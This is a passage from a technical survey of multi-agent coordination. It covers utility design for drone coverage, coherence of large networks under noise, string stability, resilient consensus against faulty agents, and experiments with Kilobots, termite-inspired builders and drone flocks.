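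The choice between marginal contributions and Gairing's rule depends on how the agents will learn. With marginal contributions and log-linear learning, a team that runs for long enough will spend most of its time at the best outcome. If agents must stop at the first equilibrium they find, Gairing's rule is safer. Combining Gairing's rule with log-linear learning does not give both benefits, because log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, and under Gairing's rule the potential is not the team's objective. In the example with A and D, the potential is 1.418 when both drones are at A and 1.4 when they split up, so log-linear learning favours keeping both at A.

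### One more number removes the trade-off

Ramaswamy and colleagues also show that a little information from outside an agent's own options can remove the conflict. Each drone compares two numbers:

- the value of the best area among its own options that no other drone is watching;
- the value of the best unwatched area that the team could reach through a chain of replacements, in which this drone takes over a second drone's area, the second takes over a third's, and so on until the last drone moves to the unwatched area. The chain may also consist of this drone's move alone.

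If the first number is at least as large as the second, the drone uses marginal contributions. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

In the first example, drone 2 at C has no useful unwatched option, but if it replaced drone 1, drone 1 could go to B. Drone 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule and moves to A, and drone 1 then goes to B. In the second example, no chain leads to anything better than D, so drone 2 uses marginal contributions and goes to D. The team reaches the best outcome in both cases. For all covering problems, the price of anarchy is 63.2% and the price of stability is 100%.

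Knowing the team's entire objective guarantees only 50%, so the gain comes from using the right information rather than more information. The second number may still be hard to obtain, because a chain of replacements can run through the whole team and its result can change whenever a drone moves. It is an open question whether agents could achieve the same guarantees with less information.

It also helps to know the largest number of drones that could choose the same area. *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) examines what happens when a designer has to guess this number. If it is at most two, setting f(2) to 0.5 guarantees 66.7%. The best guarantee falls to 63.6% for a maximum of three drones and to almost 63.2% for ten.

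Guessing too low reduces the guarantee by more than guessing correctly raises it. Suppose the designer knows only that crowds cannot exceed ten. Shares designed for ten guarantee 63.2% whatever the true limit is. If the designer instead assumes a limit of two and fills in the remaining shares as well as possible, the guarantee is 66.7% if the assumption is right and 59.0% if it is wrong. Paccagnan and Marden give an algorithm that needs no initial estimate, because agents learn the limit and adjust their utilities as they go. Its worst-case guarantee is at least as good as if the designer had known the limit from the start, though either approach can do better in individual problems.

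### Letting a computer choose the shares

In many tasks a second agent does add value. If each drone detects a fire with probability p, an area of value v with j drones is worth v·(1 − (1 − p)^j) to the team. Marginal contributions again guarantee only 50% for these tasks. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) gives a general method for finding better shares using linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

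A linear program finds the worst problem for a given set of shares without listing every possible map. It considers only two options per agent, its choice at the worst equilibrium and its choice in the best outcome. It groups areas by how many agents choose them only at the equilibrium, only in the best outcome, or in both. For 15 agents, there are 815 combinations of these three counts. The unknowns are the total values of the areas in each combination, and the equilibrium conditions are linear in those values. A second linear program then finds the shares whose worst problem is least bad.

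This version still assumes that every agent can count the other agents at each of its options. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extends it to any network of who can observe whom.

### Agents that cannot see each other

One agent that cannot detect another is enough to remove the advantage of Gairing's rule. If drone 1 cannot detect drone 2 in the example with A, B and C, drone 2 still joins it at A, but drone 1 acts as if it were alone there and has no reason to leave for B, so the team stays at 1 out of 2. No choice of shares can fix this, because drone 1 values A and B equally whatever drone 2 does.

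When one or more of n agents are blind, marginal contributions guarantee the larger of 1/n and 1/(1 + number of blind agents). Two blind drones in a team of 15 reduce the guarantee to a third. Singh and colleagues computed the best possible shares for 15 agents and found that they did no better than marginal contributions when one or more agents were blind. Their method covers only equilibria in which each agent settles on a fixed choice, and some problems on some networks have no such equilibrium.

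Redesigning the utilities for every possible loss of communication may not be worthwhile. Singh and colleagues also tested an objective in which an area with j drones is worth √j times its basic value. They kept the shares that were best for full information while some or all of the 15 agents became blind, or both blind and invisible to the others. The guarantee stayed close to the best that any shares could achieve with the remaining information. They showed this numerically for one objective and did not prove it in general.

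*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (Grimsman, Brown and Marden, 2022) examines how the guarantee depends on which links are missing. The objectives are submodular, meaning that an action adds no more to a collection of actions than to any part of it. Covering has this property. The paper allows any utilities that give each agent at least its marginal contribution and sum to no more than the total value.

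With full information these utilities guarantee 50%, but a few missing links can lower the guarantee sharply. Four agents that all observe each other have 12 one-way links, and removing three suitable links reduces the guarantee to 20%. The guarantee depends on how many groups there are when agents with exactly the same information are grouped together. After the three removals, every agent is in a group of its own.

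Part of this loss comes from inconsistent utilities. Grimsman and colleagues call a utility consistent if observing more agents never makes an action look more valuable, as is the case for marginal contributions. With consistent utilities, the four agents are guaranteed at least a third.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k drones cannot observe each other, and each can choose either an area shared by all of them or a private one. Every area is worth 1. A drone cannot tell which of its two areas is shared, so for any utilities, some labeling of the areas lets every drone choose the shared one, and the team gets 1 instead of k.

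Agents can also perform poorly because they do not know about distant places. *Is Limited Information Enough?* (Iwase, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for drones that consider only locations in their own Voronoi cells. If one drone's cell contains ten valuable sites and the cells of nine other drones contain none, the team may cover one site instead of ten.

Iwase and colleagues use a result by Marden that gives the general limits. If at least q of the n agents can always consider any given location, the guarantee is at least q/(n + q), but some problems reach only q/n. For ten drones with separate cells, q is 1 and the guarantee is between 9% and 10%. If five of the ten can always consider any given location, it is between 33% and 50%.

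Communication between neighbours can raise the guarantee back to 50%. In Iwase and colleagues' method, groups of neighbouring agents rearrange themselves together, and the team passes a small amount of information along a tree of links. The agents stop when no such group can improve the objective and no pair of neighbouring regions would gain enough from taking in another agent. Drones with little to do can therefore move towards places they could not see themselves. However, the messages have to travel beyond immediate neighbours, and finding the best positions for several agents at once is hard.

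### Choosing once, in order

Sometimes agents have no time to revise their choices. In greedy selection, they choose one after another, and each picks whatever adds most to the choices it knows about. If each agent knows all the earlier choices and the objective is submodular, the result is guaranteed to be at least 50% as good as the best possible outcome.

To see why, let W be the final value, and imagine adding every agent's choice from the best outcome to the final collection. Each of these choices would add no more now than at that agent's turn, when there were fewer choices to overlap with. Even then, it would have added no more than the agent's actual pick, because the agent picked the option that added most. The actual picks added W in total, so the imagined choices add at most another W, and the best outcome is worth at most 2W.

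The argument fails when agents can't see some earlier choices, because they may count value that others have already covered. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (Gharesifard and Smith, 2017) relates the loss to the shape of the information network. Its performance guarantee depends on the size of the largest set of agents that are all linked to each other. Its upper bounds on performance depend on the fewest colours needed so that no two linked agents share one.

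*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives tight bounds on performance, which falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest set of agents that decide independently. When the number of links is limited, the best design divides the agents into equal groups and lets each agent know all the earlier choices in its own group.

Suppose 12 drones form three groups of four, and each drone learns the earlier choices in its own group. At most three drones, one from each group, can then all be unaware of each other's choices. This takes 18 links, compared with 66 if every drone learns all the earlier choices. Groups of ten, one and one would have the same limit of three but would need 45 links.

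### Wrong values and new information

Agents may also disagree about how much an area is worth. Konda, Chandan and Marden (2021), in *Mission Level Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, suppose that every agent's estimate of each value can be wrong by up to a fraction δ. In the worst case, agents overvalue the areas they are watching and undervalue the ones they should move to. The best guarantee for covering problems is then

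1 − e^(−1/B), where B = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

It falls from 63.2% to 55.9% with errors of up to 10%, and to 41.6% with errors of up to 30%. These figures assume that an equilibrium exists, which is not certain when agents disagree about the values.

A designer who does not know how large the errors are should guess low. If the true limit is 30%, shares designed for perfect estimates still guarantee 41.0%, almost as much as the best shares, while shares designed for errors of up to 60% guarantee only about 38%. As the assumed error grows, the best shares move towards equal shares, which encourage crowding. Together with the finding about lost communication, this result suggests that utilities designed for good information are a reasonable default, although neither result covers every kind of objective.

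Ferguson, Paccagnan and Marden (2023) show in *The Cost of Informing Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Maximum Coverage Problems* that correcting the agents' estimates can make the worst equilibrium worse. In their example, drone 1 can watch area A, worth 1, or area B. Drone 2 can watch B or a worthless area C. B is worth 1.01 with probability 90% and 0.9 otherwise, so its average value is 0.999. Each drone's objective is its marginal contribution.

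If the drones know only B's average value, drone 1 prefers A and drone 2 takes B. This is the only equilibrium, with an average total value of 1.999. If they learn B's true value and it is 1.01, drone 1 may go to B first. Drone 2 then has nothing to gain by moving, and drone 1 will not give up 1.01 for 1. The good equilibrium still exists, but the drones may not reach it, and the average value of the worst equilibrium falls to 1.099, a loss of 45%.

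Ferguson and colleagues prove that under marginal contributions, revealing true values can at most halve the value of the worst equilibrium and never lowers the value of the best one. Under Gairing's rule, the worst equilibrium keeps at least 63.2% of its value, but the best one can lose up to 36.8%. In the example, Gairing's rule removes the bad equilibrium, because drone 2 would join drone 1 at B and drone 1 would then leave for A.

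## Noise, network size and faulty agents, from 2012

The convergence proofs for averaging assume that nothing disturbs the agents once they start and that every agent follows the rule. But wind continually pushes real drones about, and a broken or hijacked drone can send its neighbours any value. Agents under constant random disturbance never settle, so the designer needs to know how far apart they drift and whether that distance increases as the team grows.

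Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, published in a journal in 2012, showed that noise often disturbs a formation more as the number of agents grows. They call a formation coherent if it moves almost like one solid object. Their main measure is the variance of an agent's deviation from the group's average, which stays low in a coherent formation however many agents there are.

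### How random disturbances add up

Put M agents in a ring. Each one averages with its two neighbours at a rate β while its own random disturbance w pushes it about:

dx_k/dt = β(x_(k−1) − x_k) + β(x_(k+1) − x_k) + w_k.

The ring is a line with its ends joined, which makes the algebra easier and has little effect on agents far from the ends.

Any pattern of disagreement round the ring is a sum of waves, where wave n has n crests. Averaging shrinks each wave separately, at the rate

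λ_n = 2β(1 − cos(2πn/M)).

The disturbances feed all the waves equally. If they have unit strength, a wave that shrinks at rate λ has a long-run variance of 1/(2λ), so the variance per agent is

(1/M) · Σ 1/(2λ_n), summed over n from 1 to M − 1.

The longest waves contribute most to this sum because averaging shrinks them most slowly. For these waves, λ_n is about β(2πn/M)², so each term is proportional to M²/n². The sum of 1/n² stays finite as M grows, so the total grows as M² and the variance per agent grows as M. With β = 1, the variance per agent is exactly (M² − 1)/(24M), which is about 0.41 for ten agents and 4.17 for a hundred.

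An agent responds only to differences from its neighbours, and these are small in a wave that stretches across the whole team. In the ring of 100, the difference between two neighbours has a variance of just under 0.5, compared with 12.5 for two agents on opposite sides. The variance between neighbours stays below 0.5 in a ring of any size.

On a two-dimensional grid with N agents along each side, a wave has a frequency in each direction, and its term is proportional to N²/(n₁² + n₂²). The number of waves at a distance r from zero frequency grows like r, so adding up their terms means adding up 1/r, which gives a logarithm. In three dimensions the number of waves grows like r² and the sum grows like N. Multiplying by N² and dividing by the N³ agents leaves a constant. The variances per agent for β = 1, again with opposite edges joined, are:

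| Agents | Ring | Two-dimensional grid | Three-dimensional grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 171 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 41,667 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

### Strings of vehicles

Vehicles are harder to keep together because they control their acceleration, so a disturbance changes their speed before it changes their position. If the rule corrects a wave's position error with strength g and its speed error with strength f, the variance of the wave is 1/(2gf). When vehicles measure only their neighbours' relative positions and speeds, both g and f can equal λ_n. The variance of wave n is then proportional to M⁴/n⁴, and the variance per vehicle grows as M³.

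For β = 1, the variance is 0.76 with ten vehicles, 695 with a hundred and about 694,000 with a thousand. Multiplying the number of vehicles by ten therefore multiplies the variance by roughly a thousand and the typical deviation by about 32. Adding dimensions helps less than it did for averaging. The variance grows as M on a two-dimensional grid and as the cube root of M in three dimensions, and keeping it bounded would take five dimensions.

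In a simulation of 100 vehicles by Bamieh and colleagues, the whole string slowly stretched and contracted, while the gaps between neighbouring vehicles looked well controlled. They conclude that this motion is not a safety problem, although it may reduce how much traffic a road can carry. But in their analysis, the variance of each gap also grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, M, when all measurements are relative, so a long enough string would need wider gaps to avoid collisions.

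### What the lower bound assumes

Bamieh and colleagues prove that the growth rates are the same for every rule in a broad class. The rule must be linear and memoryless, and every agent must use the same one. Each agent responds only to others within a fixed number of links, treats those on either side alike, and handles each direction of motion separately. The average squared size of its corrections must stay below a fixed limit.

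Without a limit on corrections, a designer could keep the averaging ring coherent by raising β in proportion to M, but the commands would eventually exceed what any motor can deliver. If corrections are limited and the range is fixed, the weights in the rule are bounded. A rule with bounded weights that uses only differences between nearby agents can shrink a long wave at a rate of at most a constant times (n/M)², so the same sums apply.

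If every vehicle also knows its own speed over the ground, the variance on a line grows as M instead of M³. Drag has the same effect without a sensor, because it slows a vehicle according to its own speed, whatever its neighbours are doing. If every vehicle knows its absolute position and speed, measured against a shared frame, the variance stays bounded for any number of vehicles.

Tegling, Mitra and colleagues (2017), in *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks*, give each controller one stored number that it can share with nearby controllers. With only relative measurements, this memory does not improve the growth rates, and some designs become unstable as the network grows. In their simulations, strings of 20 to 200 vehicles whose ends are not joined show the same accordion motion.

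Memory does help a vehicle that has an accurate speedometer. Tegling and Sandberg (2017), in *On the Coherence of Large-Scale Networks with Distributed PI and PD Control*, have each vehicle add up its speed over time, which tells it how far it has travelled. Small errors would build up in these running totals, so the vehicles also average them with their neighbours. The variance per vehicle then stays below

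(f + c·g₀) / (2·K·f·g₀),

where f, g₀ and K are the weights on position differences, the vehicle's own speed and its running total, and c is the strength of the averaging between totals. If all four are 1, the variance stays below 1 in any connected network. Without the totals, a ring with the same weights would have a variance of about 4 with 100 vehicles and 41 with 1,000. The method also works the other way round. If the lead vehicle broadcasts its position, so that the others can work out their own, they can estimate their speeds from how those positions change.

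Adding a leader that ignores the other agents can slow a group's recovery from a disturbance. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) simulated randomly linked vehicle formations in which one vehicle suddenly slowed down. Without a leader, formations of 20 and 100 vehicles both recovered in under 20 seconds. With such a leader, the smaller formation took nearly four times as long and the larger one about 20 times as long.

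### When a disturbance grows from car to car

String instability is a different fault, in which each vehicle responds to a disturbance more strongly than the one ahead. It can happen when only the lead vehicle is disturbed.

Suppose each car accelerates by its position error relative to the car ahead plus the difference in their speeds, and the lead car sways back and forth about its intended position at ω radians per second. Each car then sways more or less than the one ahead by the factor

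√((1 + ω²) / ((1 − ω²)² + ω²)).

At ω = 1, which is one sway every 6.3 seconds, the factor is √2. A sway of 10 centimetres in the lead car becomes 3.2 metres ten cars back. If each car also slows down in proportion to how far its own speed exceeds the cruising speed, the factor becomes 1/√(1 + ω²), which is never more than 1. The same sway then shrinks to about 3 millimetres.

This second string is stable but still not coherent. The factor is almost 1 for very slow swaying, so slow disturbances travel a long way down the string. If every car receives its own random pushes of unit strength, the variance of a car's position is about 5 for the hundredth car and 56 for the ten-thousandth, growing roughly as the square root of the number of cars. The variance grows faster, in proportion to M, when cars with speedometers respond equally to the cars ahead and behind. *Optimal Control of Vehicular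 Formations with Nearest Neighbor Interactions* (2011) also finds that dropping this symmetry can significantly improve coherence.

Recent designs deal with string instability better than with random noise. Hansson and Tegling (2025), in *Compositional design for time-varying and nonlinear coordination*, build a rule for vehicles out of two averaging rules run in series. If the Laplacians of the two averaging rules are L₁ and L₂, the vehicles' accelerations are

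−(L₁ + L₂)v − L₂L₁x,

where x and v list the vehicles' deviations from their intended positions and speeds. In a string where each car follows the one ahead, a car works out its own position error relative to that car and sends it by radio to the car behind. Each car then responds to the difference between its own error and the one it receives. It needs information from two links away, or one extra message, but no absolute measurement.

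The positions and speeds converge if, in each of the two graphs, some vehicle's information can reach all the others. The same construction also works with changing links, bounded delays and limits on the motors if each averaging rule meets additional conditions. According to Hansson and Tegling, the basic version also avoids string instability and the instability that some conventional rules tend to develop as a network grows.

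However, the basic rule is linear, local and memoryless and uses only relative measurements, so the lower bound for random disturbances still applies to a symmetric version. In a ring where both Laplacians are the same and vehicles respond equally to both sides, g is λ² and f is 2λ. The variance per vehicle then grows as M⁵, faster than M³. A designer who expects steady gusts along a long string should still look for an absolute measurement.

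*Mesh Stability Guaranteed Rigid Body Networks Using Control and Topology Co-Design* (2025) extends string stability to networks of quadrotors by choosing the controller and the links together. In its simulations, the limit on how much the network amplified disturbances stayed at 3.21 as groups merged and split. A consensus-based controller used for comparison had to be retuned after such changes. The quadrotors at the front needed more information from those behind, since errors that start there can spread through the whole network. *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols* (2026) points out that consensus theory and string-stability analysis have developed largely separately, and connects them for agents with more complicated dynamics and richer communication.

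If disturbances have a known maximum size, an adaptive rule can keep the disagreement within a chosen limit. *Scale-Free delta-Level Coherent Output Synchronization of Multi-Agent Systems with Adaptive Protocols* (2026) tested one such design, unchanged, on branching networks of 5, 25 and 121 agents, and the disagreement stayed within the chosen limit in all three. This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers fixed linear rules with limited corrections. An adaptive rule can respond more strongly when needed, so a designer should check how much effort it requires as the network grows.

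### One stubborn agent

Shared measurements from a leader improve coherence, but they also let a faulty leader mislead everyone. In a group that uses averaging, any faulty agent can mislead the others. Suppose three drones in a line hold the values 0, 0 and 9, and drone 3 has a stuck sensor and keeps sending 9. The other two continue with plain averaging and hold 0 and 3 after one step, then 1.5 and 4 after two. Their distance from 9 then shrinks by a sixth per step, and after 20 steps drone 1 is at 8.7. The two drones follow the faulty one by the same mathematics that lets a group follow a chosen leader.

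LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence, a trimming rule called W-MSR. The designer picks a number F, the most faulty neighbours that any honest agent should have to tolerate. At each step, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
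3. It averages its own value with whatever is left.

The agent does not need to know which agents are faulty or what the rest of the network looks like. Its new value stays within the range of the honest agents' current values. The agent keeps a false value above that range only if at least F other values are higher, which would require more than F faulty neighbours. The same holds for false values below the range.

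In a network of five drones, A to E, every pair is linked except D and E, and F is 1. A is faulty and always sends 100. B, C, D and E start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. B discards 100 and averages 2, 4, 6 and 8 to get 5. C discards 100 and 2 and averages the rest to get 6. D and E also discard 100 and 2, and get 5 and 6 respectively. After one step, the range of the four working drones' values has fallen from 6 to 1, and they eventually converge to about 5.77. With plain averaging, they would all converge to 100.

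They do not find the mean of the honest agents' values, which is 5. A faulty agent can also send plausible values. LeBlanc and colleagues note that, in their own test network, it could steer the group to any value within the honest agents' starting range by holding that value. The rule also discards true readings that are unusual. If only one drone has measured a sudden rise in the wind, its neighbours will treat that reading as a fault.

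### Why connectivity is not enough

A network's connectivity is, roughly, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. If agents can use information about routes through the network, a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough to overcome F faulty agents that each send the same value to all their neighbours. Trimming can fail in a network with this connectivity even when no agent is faulty.

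Suppose eight drones watch a fire, four on each side. Each is linked to the other three on its own side and to two on the far side. The drones on one side start with the value 3, those on the other start with 7, and F is 2. Every drone on the low side receives exactly two higher values and discards them. Every drone on the high side likewise discards the two lower values it receives. No drone ever changes its value, although the network's connectivity is 5, exactly 2F + 1.

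Larger networks can fail in the same way. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes two equal groups in which every agent is linked to all the others in its own group and to one partner in the other group. With 100 agents the connectivity is 50, yet setting F to 1 cuts the groups off from each other. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that the outcome depends on whether some agent gets enough information directly from outside its own group.

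LeBlanc and colleagues formalise this by calling a network r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. The network of eight drones is not 3-robust, because it can be split into two groups such that no drone has three neighbours in the other group.

Sometimes one well-connected agent is too few, because it may be the faulty one. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a 3-robust network with two groups, each containing only one agent with three outside neighbours. If both of those agents are faulty and never change their values, they can keep the groups apart. A network is therefore called (r, s)-robust if every two such groups meet one of these conditions:

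- every agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group;
- at least s agents in the two groups combined have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

On a fixed network, the conditions under which trimming brings the honest agents to agreement depend on how the faulty agents behave. A malicious agent can send any value but sends the same one to all its neighbours, as happens when agents communicate by broadcast. A Byzantine agent can send different values to different neighbours.

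| Faulty agents | Condition |
|---|---|
| At most F malicious agents in the whole team | The network must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |
| At most F malicious agents among any honest agent's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| At most F Byzantine agents, in the whole team or among any honest agent's neighbours | The network of honest agents must be (F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |

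In the Byzantine case, a designer who does not know which agents will fail can make the whole network (2F + 1)-robust, which ensures that the honest agents form an (F + 1)-robust network.

The proof that agreement follows resembles the shrinking-hull argument. Suppose the highest and lowest honest values stop approaching each other while still apart. Robustness ensures that, of the group of agents near the top and the group near the bottom, at least one contains an honest agent with too many neighbours outside its group to discard them all. That agent must move inwards by at least a fixed fraction. Repeating this empties one of the groups of honest agents, contradicting the assumption that the range had stopped shrinking. The theorem about one possible crash does not apply, because the agents act in synchronised rounds and, as in plain averaging, never make a final decision.

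The network does not have to be robust all the time. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 agents in which the agent with the most links was malicious. In nine out of every ten steps, they removed about half the links at random. The honest agents still reached agreement, but more slowly.

### What robustness costs

Lee and Panagou (2025) prove in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* that an r-robust network with two-way links has at least 3r(r − 1)/2 of them, however many agents there are. A network that relies on 3-robustness to guarantee protection against one Byzantine neighbour therefore needs at least 9 links, and one that relies on 5-robustness to guarantee protection against two Byzantine neighbours needs at least 30.

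These minimums are exact for the smallest possible teams. Five agents need 9 of their 10 possible links, and nine agents need 30 of 36. Lee and Panagou show how to choose the links, but the resulting networks have no spare ones. In their simulation of nine agents, two of them Byzantine, removing a single link stopped the honest agents from agreeing. Checking whether an arbitrary network is r-robust is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network, and it is usually easier to design a network to be robust from the start.

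A large team needs a smaller share of its possible links than a small team does if the number of faults stays small. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network remains r-robust when a new agent links to any r existing agents. A designer could start with the 30-link network of nine drones and add 91 more one at a time, linking each to five drones already in the network. The 100 drones would have 485 of the 4,950 possible links, and each could tolerate two Byzantine neighbours.

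Distance can make this impossible. Drones spread around a long fire can hear only those within radio range. If each hears only one drone on either side and F is 1, a drone whose value lies between its neighbours' values discards both. A large ring is 3-robust only if every drone hears about three others on each side, because the drone at the end of an arc has neighbours outside the arc in only one direction. With even spacing, this takes three times the radio range needed to hear one drone on each side.

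Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, extend trimming to values relayed by other agents and show that the network can then have fewer direct links. However, the agents have to send more messages, and values that travel different distances may arrive at different times.

Another option is to guarantee agreement for only part of the team. In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), followers exchange messages to work out whether they belong to a part of the changing network that is robust enough to track the leaders safely. The rest of the team can then have a guarantee even if one agent is poorly connected.

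Agents that can detect faulty neighbours can cut them off instead of trimming, but this may also isolate honest agents. In a simulation in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), agents 1 and 9 were Byzantine, and removing agent 9 disconnected agents 7 and 10 from the other honest agents. An earlier method that relied on the remaining links failed, but the new method added links between honest agents, and they reached agreement. On the same network, trimming with F = 2 prevented agreement even without an attack. Adding links works only if there are honest agents within range.

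## Local rules on real robots, from 2014

Trimming protects a group against the faulty agents its designer planned for. Trials on real robots also reveal faults missing from the model, and two experiments published in 2014 show that much of a working system is there to handle them.

### A thousand robots that measure only distance

Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal built 1,024 Kilobots, small robots that use two vibrating motors to slide across a table, and programmed them to assemble into shapes supplied by a user. Most robot groups at the time had 10 to 50 members. A Kilobot communicates by bouncing infrared light off the table, with a range of 10 centimetres, or about three robot diameters. It uses the strength of the signal to measure how far away the sender is, but it cannot determine the sender's direction.

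All the robots run the same program and store the same picture of the target shape. They start tightly packed, with no idea where they are. The user places four specially programmed seed robots beside the group to fix the position and orientation of the shape. The other robots then combine three behaviours:

- **Distance gradient.** A seed broadcasts a number that goes up by one each time a robot passes it on. Each robot's number therefore gives its distance from the seed through the group, counted in links.
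- **Edge-following.** A robot moves round the outside of the group by measuring its distance to the robots on the edge.
- **Self-localisation.** The seeds are the origin of a coordinate system. A robot that can measure its distance to three stationary robots with known positions, not all in a line, can calculate its own position.

For example, suppose the three known robots are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), in centimetres, and a newcomer measures squared distances of 13, 25 and 13. Subtracting the second from the first gives 12x − 36 = −12, so x is 2. Subtracting the third from the first gives 12y − 36 = 0, so y is 3. Once the newcomer stops, later arrivals can use it as a reference.

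A robot compares its gradient number with its neighbours' to find out whether it is on the outer edge. If it is, it sets off at a random time, which prevents congestion, and follows the edge to the seeds. Once inside the target shape, it stops permanently when it is about to leave the shape or is next to a stopped robot with the same gradient number, so the shape fills up in layers.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that this works for any shape without holes, subject to a few restrictions, but the proof assumes better robots than they had. When a thousand robots ran for hours, some motors failed and some robots pushed others out of place. A single stuck robot can block everyone following the edge behind it, and a displaced robot that still broadcasts its old position passes the error on to robots that arrive later.

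A Kilobot has no sensor that can detect when it has failed to move or when somebody has pushed it, but it can infer either fault from how its distances to its neighbours change. A robot that has failed to move can restart its motors or signal others to go round it. One that has been pushed can recalculate its position.

With these additions, the full group formed two different shapes, each in about 12 hours. The team also ran 11 smaller trials, including ten in which about 100 robots formed the same rectangle. Every trial finished without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot. Small position errors added up and warped the whole outline of the shapes. Traffic jams also formed behind slow robots, and moving robots bumped into the starting group and made its edges jagged, neither of which idealised models had predicted.

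### Bricks that carry information

The Kilobots exchange messages constantly, but termites can coordinate with far less direct communication, by responding to changes other termites have made to the mound. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* calls this stigmergy. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, used it to coordinate climbing robots that built structures from foam bricks.

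The user specifies the finished structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into a map that every robot carries. The map gives the final height of the stack at each site and a direction of travel between neighbouring sites. The compiler tries out directions row by row and backtracks when it gets stuck, subject to these conditions:

- Robots can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so every site needs a way in and a way out with steps no higher than that.
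- The directions must not form a loop, because a loop could force a robot to push a brick into a gap between two others, which is mechanically difficult.

The compiler either finds a suitable map or shows that none exists. In the worst case the search takes time exponential in the number of sites, but it happens only once, before the robots start.

A robot follows the arrows with a brick and looks only at the site it is on and the sites next to it. It adds its brick to the current site if three things are true:

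1. The stack there is still below its final height.
2. Each neighbouring site that leads into this one is either higher than this one or finished.
3. Each site that this one leads to is at the same height as this one, unless the map shows that their final heights differ by more than one brick, in which case no robot will travel between them.

The robot moves on one site and places the brick behind it.

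Suppose three sites in a row should end up 1, 2 and 1 bricks high. The first already holds the seed brick, and the other two, A and B, are empty. The first robot puts a brick at A. The second robot finds that A needs another brick but B is still empty. A second brick at A would create a two-brick drop that no robot could descend, so the robot moves on and fills B. The third robot finds B filled and completes A. None of them needs information about how many robots there are or which robot placed the earlier bricks.

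The proof that building never gets stuck relies on the absence of loops. If an unfinished site A has to wait for its neighbour B, then B cannot be waiting for A, so if B is waiting too, it must be for another site. This chain of waiting sites can never lead back to A, so it must end at a site where a robot can add a brick.

In another version, robots build side paths of random length and mark a path as finished by placing a second brick on top of it. A robot that finds this mark can place another at the junction, so later robots don't have to travel down the path.

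The full system had three robots and 48 bricks, while a demonstration with 20 robots was simulated. In one filmed trial, the three robots picked up and placed bricks 16 times in 31 minutes without an error. In a longer test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, but six errors were serious enough that the researchers had to put it back on the ground and reset it. The causes included dust on a sensor, an unreported low battery and a fall. At that rate of one reset for every five bricks, a thousand-brick building would need 200 resets. People also had to reload the brick supply after each pickup and replace the batteries.

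According to the Wyss Institute, a robot that breaks or leaves does not affect the others. This is true of the information the other robots rely on, because the bricks it has placed stay where they are and remain valid. But a robot that breaks down on a narrow path is an obstacle, and Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdown among the failures a practical system would still have to handle.

### Thirty drones in a confined space

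Unlike Kilobots and climbing robots, which can stop and wait, a drone in a moving flock cannot stop immediately. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes the first decentralised flock of multicopters, with up to ten drones that shared their GPS positions by radio and did all their computing on board. The drones' flight paths tended to oscillate, and the flock could not fly faster than 4 metres per second. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) explains why and describes a flock of 30 drones that overcame the problem.

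Most flocking rules assume that a drone knows its neighbours' current velocities and can match them immediately. Suppose instead that its information is one second old and it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it approaches an obstacle at 4 metres per second, it travels 4 metres before reacting and another 2 while braking, for a total of 6. At 8 metres per second, it travels 8 metres before reacting and another 8 while braking, for a total of 16. A rule that starts correcting at a fixed distance will therefore act too late above some speed. The drones then overcorrect and oscillate, as agents do when they average with delayed measurements.

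Vásárhelyi and colleagues replaced the fixed distance with a braking curve. A drone that can slow down at a rate a can lose a speed of √(2ad) over a distance d. Ignoring the delay, a drone that can safely approach another at 8 metres per second from 8 metres away can do so at only 2 metres per second from half a metre away. The new rule reduces the difference in velocity between two drones only when it exceeds the limit for their distance, so near neighbours must fly almost in parallel, while distant ones have more freedom.

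The complete rule has many parameters that affect each other, so the team tuned them with an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for good values without changing the formula that people wrote. For each of three flying speeds, it tested 100 sets of parameters over 150 generations, with new sets based on the best earlier ones. Each test simulated 100 drones for ten minutes in a square 250 metres wide, with noise and a one-second delay. One run took between two and six days on a supercomputer.

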